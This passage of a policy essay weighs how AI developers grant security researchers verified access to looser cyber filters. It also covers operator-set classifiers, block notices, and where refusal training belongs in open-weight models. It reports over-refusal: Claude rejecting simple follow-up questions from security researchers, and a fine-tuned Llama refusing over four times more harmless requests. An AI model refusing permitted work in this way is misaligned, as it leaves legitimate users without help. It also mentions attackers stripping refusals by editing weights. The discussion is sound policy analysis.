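Large institutions have an advantage. An individual can't get beyond Anthropic's lowest level, so an independent researcher who writes exploits for authorised tests can't use the level meant for that work. A company's own team can apply with security certificates, published research and a named team leader. A small testing firm without well-known credentials can still qualify, but it needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work.

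An organisation's location and clients can also matter. In an earlier version of its page, Anthropic said it considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a careful researcher in a country that raises them can do little about them.

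Anthropic can reply that its lowest level covers most defensive work, is open to individuals on any paid plan, and aims for a decision within two days. The stricter levels allow more dangerous work, so it makes sense to ask for more proof. OpenAI has tried to admit more people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's decision in the same month to give only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. The contrast shows that access doesn't have to be limited to a narrow list of institutions, though it doesn't settle which company set the better limit, because the two models weren't equally capable.

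### Settings for customers and notices for users

A business usually knows more about its employees than the model's developer does. Anthropic therefore lets an approved company's administrators decide who gets the looser filters. They can assign access by role, or by workspace for software that uses the model directly. A bank could give its security team Defense access and leave the normal filters on for everyone else. On Anthropic's smaller business plan, access applies to every user.

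These settings let the customer choose who gets an exception, while Anthropic still decides what the exception covers. An operator that runs its own classifier has more freedom. With Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, it can choose whether to block "controversial" content. Both kinds of setting can prevent wrongful blocks when the operator has information the filter lacks. But neither makes the filter more accurate, so a careless operator can allow more harm.

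Telling users about a block can make it less disruptive, though the request is still blocked. When Claude blocked Helton's request, the notice named the policy, linked to the application form, and suggested editing the message, starting a new session or switching models. While studying a worm that attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a writer for AppSec Santa (2026) got a similar notice and followed the link to the form. Without the notice, the writer might have mistaken the block for a fault.

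A refusal notice is less useful if it doesn't identify the cause. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that earlier messages in a conversation caused Claude to reject even simple follow-up questions, so security researchers had to start again. A notice that identified the offending message could have saved them the work. But precise notices also help attackers learn what triggers a filter. A developer can limit this by giving details only to verified users, who are also better placed to appeal. An Anthropic e-mail reproduced by Fintable (2026) invites an approved organisation to report suspected false positives and promises to review the specific block. If Anthropic uses such reports as training examples, they could make the filter more accurate, because they are real requests that it wrongly blocked.

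### Who should set the filters on open-weight models?

The developer of an open-weight model can't check users or adjust a filter after release, so it has to decide how much refusal training to build in and how much to leave to whoever runs the model.

The best argument for leaving more decisions to the operator is that the right rules often depend on the setting. A publisher of crime novels, a children's homework service and a team of forum moderators need different rules about violence and slurs. A developer that trains one cautious model for all of them will get many cases wrong, and the operators may find that caution hard to undo. Built-in refusals also do little to stop a determined attacker, who can change the weights, so they mainly hinder honest users.

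Operators can add refusals themselves, as Xue and colleagues did with their uncensored version of Llama 3. But even after fine-tuning with matched examples, the model refused more than four times as many harmless requests as it had before. A small operator that copied the method without testing for over-refusal could end up with a worse product than the developer would have supplied.

One argument against relying on operators to add filters is that many people who run a model never will. Some want the harmful output, and many more will run the model as they downloaded it, so its default behavior is the only safeguard. Operators may also lack the money or skill to test a filter, as one popular classifier's poor results in Arabic suggest. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

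These arguments apply to different harms. If a model writes an insult it shouldn't, the damage is usually limited and the operator can correct it, so developers can reasonably leave rules about insults to operators and publish a well-tested filter with the model. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, it could harm people unconnected to the operator, and a single careless or malicious operator would be enough to let that happen. The developer should therefore deal with that danger before release. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the training data is more promising than refusal training, provided it works as well on large models as it has in experiments.
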